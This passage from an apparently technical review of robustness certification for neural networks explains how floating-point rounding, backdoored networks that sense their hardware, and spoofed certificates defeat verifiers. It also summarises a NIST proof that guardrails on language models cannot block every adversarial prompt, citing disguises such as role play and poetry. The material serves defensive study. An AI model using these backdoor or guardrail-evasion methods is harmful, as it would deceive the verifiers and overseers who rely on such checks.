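Training rarely produces such constants. But rounding can also falsify a certificate in an ordinary network if the input lies close enough to the edge of what the verifier can prove. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs. Their target was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on small convolutional networks trained to resist attacks. The search has three steps:

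1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just proves it safe, so that scaling its brightness down by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation region where the margin is smallest.
3. Make tiny random changes to that point, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, until the running network misclassifies it.

They tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example in a region that the verifier had declared safe. Winograd convolution, a fast method with the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82, and the least affected implementation accounted for 8. Whether a certificate holds can therefore depend on which convolution routine a software library uses.

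These images are deliberately borderline, so the result does not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN's looser bounds left some margin, and it proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard warn that creating the same slack by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 gives no guarantee, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network. They also designed a network for which CROWN's certificate was misleading. The network compares a constant score of 0.0000001 with the output of a neuron that should never activate, but rounding error activated it.

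### Networks built to deceive a verifier

An attacker may well be able to choose a network's weights, since a company might use a verifier to vet networks from outside suppliers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger. MIPVerify missed it because of rounding errors in its optimisation solver. As a defence, they propose changing the weights very slightly, which upsets the finely balanced numbers the attack needs. This counters one kind of attack but does not make the solver's arithmetic sound.

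Exact arithmetic would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but the network itself would still round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code is formally proved correct. It uses a Lipschitz constant to certify radii in the l2 norm. On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii the networks were meant for, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

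Murray then altered the MNIST network much as in the example above, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search now found an image within the radius that the network classifies differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered with a larger constant, the search disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true number of false certificates may be higher in both cases, because the search can miss counterexamples.

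Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect what kind of computer they are running on. One of their detectors adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53, then subtracts 2^53. In double precision, this order gives 512. If the computer starts with 2^53 instead, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0. Programs that run calculations in parallel often change the order of additions to save time, so a network can use the result to switch its behaviour.

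The switch can make an accurate classifier mislabel almost every image. A network with a simpler detector, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of MNIST images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time. Another network had the same two accuracies in single and double precision.

Szász and colleagues then checked whether verifiers would notice. A verifier that covers every way of running the network should certify none of the images. The table shows which backdoors the verifiers found:

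| Verifier | Precision | Order of addition: easy | Order: harder | Order: hardest | Zombori and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

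The last column shows that bound propagation avoids errors in an optimisation solver but does not protect against a network that behaves differently on another machine. That danger is only a possible one, because none of the eight computing set-ups tested triggered the hardest backdoor. The backdoors in the other columns do work.

Rounding caused disputes over counterexamples in the 2025 verification competition, even though no attacker was involved. Kaulen and colleagues had not come across this problem in earlier years. When they tried a tolerance of 10^−6, two tools swapped places in the ranking. A tolerance can settle how to award points, but a user still needs to know what the network will do on their own machine.

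### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy keeps the proof in exact arithmetic and adds a bound on how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the region. Murray's new certifier requires a margin large enough to satisfy the exact proof and also absorb the rounding error. It rejected every certificate that the searches had disproved, takes milliseconds per image, and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly, an existing verifier that allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks in single precision. Murray's method so far handles only fully connected networks, which are much simpler than most image classifiers.

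Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds contain the values a running network computes if the verifier rounds outwards and adds numbers in exactly the same order as the network. This guarantee requires the network to run on a computer that always uses the same order. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary.

Another option is to run the network in whole-number arithmetic. Additions are then exact as long as the numbers stay within range, so their order doesn't matter, but the verifier has to check the rounded network. Tools that analyse the program code directly could in principle cover every such detail, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that they scale poorly and that earlier studies found many incorrect results in some settings.

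### Rounding in randomised smoothing

The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap, so that no classifier can reliably tell which input a copy came from. Computer arithmetic can break this assumption. Suppose the noise always comes in multiples of 0.01. Every noisy copy of the input 0.003 then has a 3 in the third decimal place, and every copy of 0.008 has an 8. A classifier that uses this digit could give one answer to all copies of the first input and another to all copies of the second, so the vote for the first answer would fall from 100% to zero between inputs only 0.005 apart.

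Real floating-point noise is much finer, but it leaves similar traces. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) constructs a case where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. It also uses the effect to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to learn to detect such traces, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier, including one from a dishonest supplier.

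Voráček and Hein fix this problem by restricting the inputs to a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels of an image, and using noise whose probabilities the program can handle exactly. On the image classifiers they tested, this gave certificates very similar to the usual ones at about the same speed, so there is little reason to keep the unsound version for ordinary images.

### Proofs that another program can check

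A bug in the verifier can also produce a false certificate. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but that doesn't work for a "safe" verdict. The verifier can instead output a proof of the verdict that a small independent program can check.

For the example network at radius 0.6, splitting the second neuron was enough. When that neuron is active, out2 equals x1 − x2. Out1 is at least x1 + x2, so the gap, out2 − out1, is at most −2·x2. Since x2 is at least 0.4, the gap is at most −0.8, but a failure requires a gap of at least 0.1.

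This argument combines three constraints, counting x2 ≥ 0.4 twice, so the verifier only has to record the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 for this case. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The verifier may take days to find the right splits and multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare numbers, and confirm that the splits cover every case and that the constraints match the network and the property.

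Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They report that, on the aircraft networks, it succeeded in almost all cases and slowed the verifier only slightly. The main drawback is the length of the proof, since every case that the search closes needs its own list of multipliers. A search with 1.5 million splits, about as many as Reluplex needed for the first aircraft property, leaves just over 1.5 million cases to record. Checking the proof in exact fractions is also slower than using ordinary arithmetic.

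Research on producing proofs now extends beyond Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues cite one method from the developers of NeuralSAT and another that constructs proofs using a simplified version of the network. But VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, so most users still have to trust the verifier's code.

Buyers should also ask which part of a certifier has a formal proof. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed the theory behind Murray's certifier, but the certifier is a separate Python program with no such proof. Murray tested another certifier whose code did have a formal proof, but that certifier assumed that the network computes exactly.

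### A strong certificate for the wrong class

Even a perfect proof about the deployed program can mislead a user who treats a large certified radius as a sign that the answer is correct. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker can change an image so that the classifier mislabels it and issues a large certificate for the wrong class. They call their method the Shadow Attack and the result a "spoofed" certificate.

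The attack ignores the usual limit on distance and tries to keep the change natural-looking. It adjusts the change δ to increase

(classifier's loss on x + δ) − λ1 × (colour shift) − λ2 × (roughness) − λ3 × (difference between colour channels).

The roughness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the changes smooth. The last term keeps the red, green and blue changes similar, so the result looks like a shadow or a change in lighting. The weights λ1 to λ3 set the strength of each term. For a smoothed classifier, the attack averages the loss over many noisy copies of the image. This pushes the image deep into the wrong class, where that class wins the vote by a wide margin and the certified radius is therefore large.

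A change to an image can look slight and still be very large by the usual distance measures. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 20 of 255 intensity levels moves it an l2 distance of about 4.3, while most smoothing certificates have radii of around 1 or less. Ghiasi and colleagues used such changes to fool smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as networks trained with CROWN-IBP. The certificates for the altered images had radii comparable to those for genuine images, and in several settings larger.

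The attack does not disprove any certificate, because the altered image is always outside the region that the original's certificate covers. If the original image has a certified radius R1 and the altered one has a certified radius R2 for a different class, the two regions cannot overlap, so the images must be at least R1 + R2 apart.

The attack does show that certificates are not a reliable way to screen inputs. Suppose a system accepts any image with a certified radius of at least 0.5 and sends the rest to a person. An attacker can get a wrong answer accepted by making a larger, smoother change to an image. The attack does not inflate certified accuracy on a labelled test set, because that measure counts only correct answers on images the evaluator chose.

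A certificate for the transformation itself can close part of the gap. TSS, for example, covers brightness changes of a stated size, but the Shadow Attack can darken different parts of an image by different amounts, which a single brightness setting does not describe. A system can also flag inputs that look unlike its training data, though such a filter does not provide a proof.

### What the specification leaves out

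A certificate covers only its specification, the formal statement of what the verifier has to prove, so it may not cover a change such as a shadow. A specification can also sound much broader than it is. Kaulen and colleagues describe the MetaRoom benchmark, in which a robot's camera may move or turn, but only by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Certifying that range is a useful test of a verifier, but the certificate is of little use for a robot that travels across a room.

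For text, the safeNLP benchmark turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. Its designers generate variations of a sentence with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains all their points. A verifier checks whether a network classifies every point in the box correctly. A certificate for the box covers every generated variation, but an attacker's paraphrase may fall outside the box.

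The requirement on the output can also be too weak. In a benchmark for YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, a property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A network could satisfy this property and still report a pedestrian who isn't there. If a car might brake hard for that pedestrian, the specification needs another condition.

A certificate can also mislead because of the system around the network. Suppose a camera produces an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the software shrinks it to 32 by 32 by keeping one pixel from each block. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, fewer than 0.1% of the total, controls the network's entire input. A certificate at 8/255 covers changes of up to 8 steps per pixel in the small image, so it does not cover an attack that changes the kept pixels by more than that. Averaging each block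 would make this attack much harder, but a proof about changes to the camera image would still have to cover the resizing step.

Engineers can include more of the system in the proof. The cersyve benchmark builds a controller and the equations of motion into a network, and a verifier has to check that the controller is safe in all states within stated limits. Safety over all these states is a much stronger claim than robustness around a few points, but it depends on the equations being right. A small-drone benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies to the imitation, and engineers still have to bound how much it differs from the real drone.

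A network's published certified accuracy can become obsolete when the data change, even though every individual certificate stays valid. For example, a network might have a certified accuracy of 60% on a test set of daytime images but 10% on night images. If a fifth of the images in service are taken at night, its certified accuracy falls to 50%. The owner can detect this drop only by collecting and labelling new images.

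### Which model is running?

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and a user needs evidence that the running system contains them. In computer security, this kind of evidence is called attestation. It usually works as follows:

1. Protected hardware in the device computes a hash of the software and the model file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does.
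2. The user sends the device a random number, which prevents it from reusing an old reply.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the robustness certificate.

Attestation identifies the model but doesn't test it, so a fragile or backdoored network can be attested as reliably as a robust one. It also requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer. A hash of the weights alone is not enough, because in networks by Szász and colleagues, identical weights gave an accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11% depending on how the computer ran them. The certificate and the attestation should therefore both specify the software libraries, the number format and how many inputs the network processes at once.

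*TAO* (2025) describes a cryptographic protocol for checking that somebody ran a neural network's computation correctly, which can reduce the need for trusted hardware. Different machines round differently, so the protocol accepts results within a tolerance for each type of operation. If two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. The protocol provides evidence that the right computation took place, but not that the network is robust. If two scores are closer than the tolerance, it may not settle which class the network should have predicted.

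Zero-knowledge proofs can link a certified network to the one that answers customers. They let a provider prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that ties it to specific weights while keeping them hidden. Computing a bound on a margin is a fixed series of arithmetic steps, so the provider can prove that the committed weights give a positive bound for a particular input. A second proof can show that the answer a customer received came from the same weights.

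*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for fairness. It gives a customer a certificate that the model treats similar people alike, with a zero-knowledge proof that the certificate is correct for the committed weights. It handles only fully connected networks. Such proofs take far more computing than the calculation they cover, and they generally use whole numbers, so they apply to a rounded version of the network. For a large image classifier, having an independent laboratory inspect the weights is still more practical.

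### What standards and regulators ask

No standard or law discussed here sets a certified radius that a network must reach. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. A supplier can follow it and still prove a property too weak for the buyer's purpose, so a buyer who receives a claim of conformity still needs to know the norm, the radius and the results.

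Aviation guidance covers more of the process around the proof. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and demonstrate that the trained model is stable and robust. EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of evidence. It also asks for evidence about both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft, which directly addresses the problem of rounding.

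The aerospace company Collins, which worked with EASA on a 2023 report about formal methods, contributed a benchmark in which robustness is only one of three properties to verify. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft part will last. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a verifier has to check that the estimate stays stable when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40% (robustness), that it moves in the right direction as a reading rises or falls, and that it stays within an expected range under given conditions.

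Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't require a mathematical proof. A robustness certificate could support a developer's case on adversarial examples, but it proves nothing about faults, errors in the system's surroundings or manipulated training data, which the article also covers. A single test before release is also hard to rely on, because the system must perform consistently throughout its life.

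### Does NIST's proof rule out one-off certification?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect a chatbot or other system built on a language model from every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that determine which requests the system should refuse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised the proof in June 2026.

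The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and a policy that forbids infinitely many of them, which is plausible because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. It also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. In the preprint, Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement that every program which outputs a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
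2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
3. This program hardly grows with n, because n appears in it only once. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n, so it can never output such a prompt without contradicting the statement.
4. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

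The four steps alone do not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker can't prove concerns the minimum length of a program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocks everything is a finite rule that no prompt can evade, though it is useless. A proof about practical guardrails would have to use the fact that they must also let legitimate requests through.

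The conclusion may still be right for any useful filter. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a harmful request, such as poetry, role play and pictures made of letters, and cites a study in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The preprint also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, so a complete list of forbidden prompts would be finite but far too long for anyone to compile.

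The NIST argument concerns the broad claim that a system is safe from every possible prompt, so it doesn't contradict a robustness certificate. A certificate covers a fixed network and a stated set of changes, and Reluplex can check whether it holds in a finite number of steps. The text filter described earlier, which checks a prompt with up to 20 final tokens removed, also has a limited guarantee, which holds because it doesn't cover rewording.

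For that broader problem, NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. NIST contrasts this with a "one and done" approach to security. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

The advice also makes sense for image classifiers, since attackers can use changes that the specification leaves out, but every update that alters the weights produces a new network, so the owner has to repeat the proofs. Suppose a verifier has a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and runs out of time on 700 of 10,000 test images. Those 700 alone would take more than a week on one machine. An owner who updates the network every week would need more machines, a smaller test set or a faster certifier, such as one based on Lipschitz constants.
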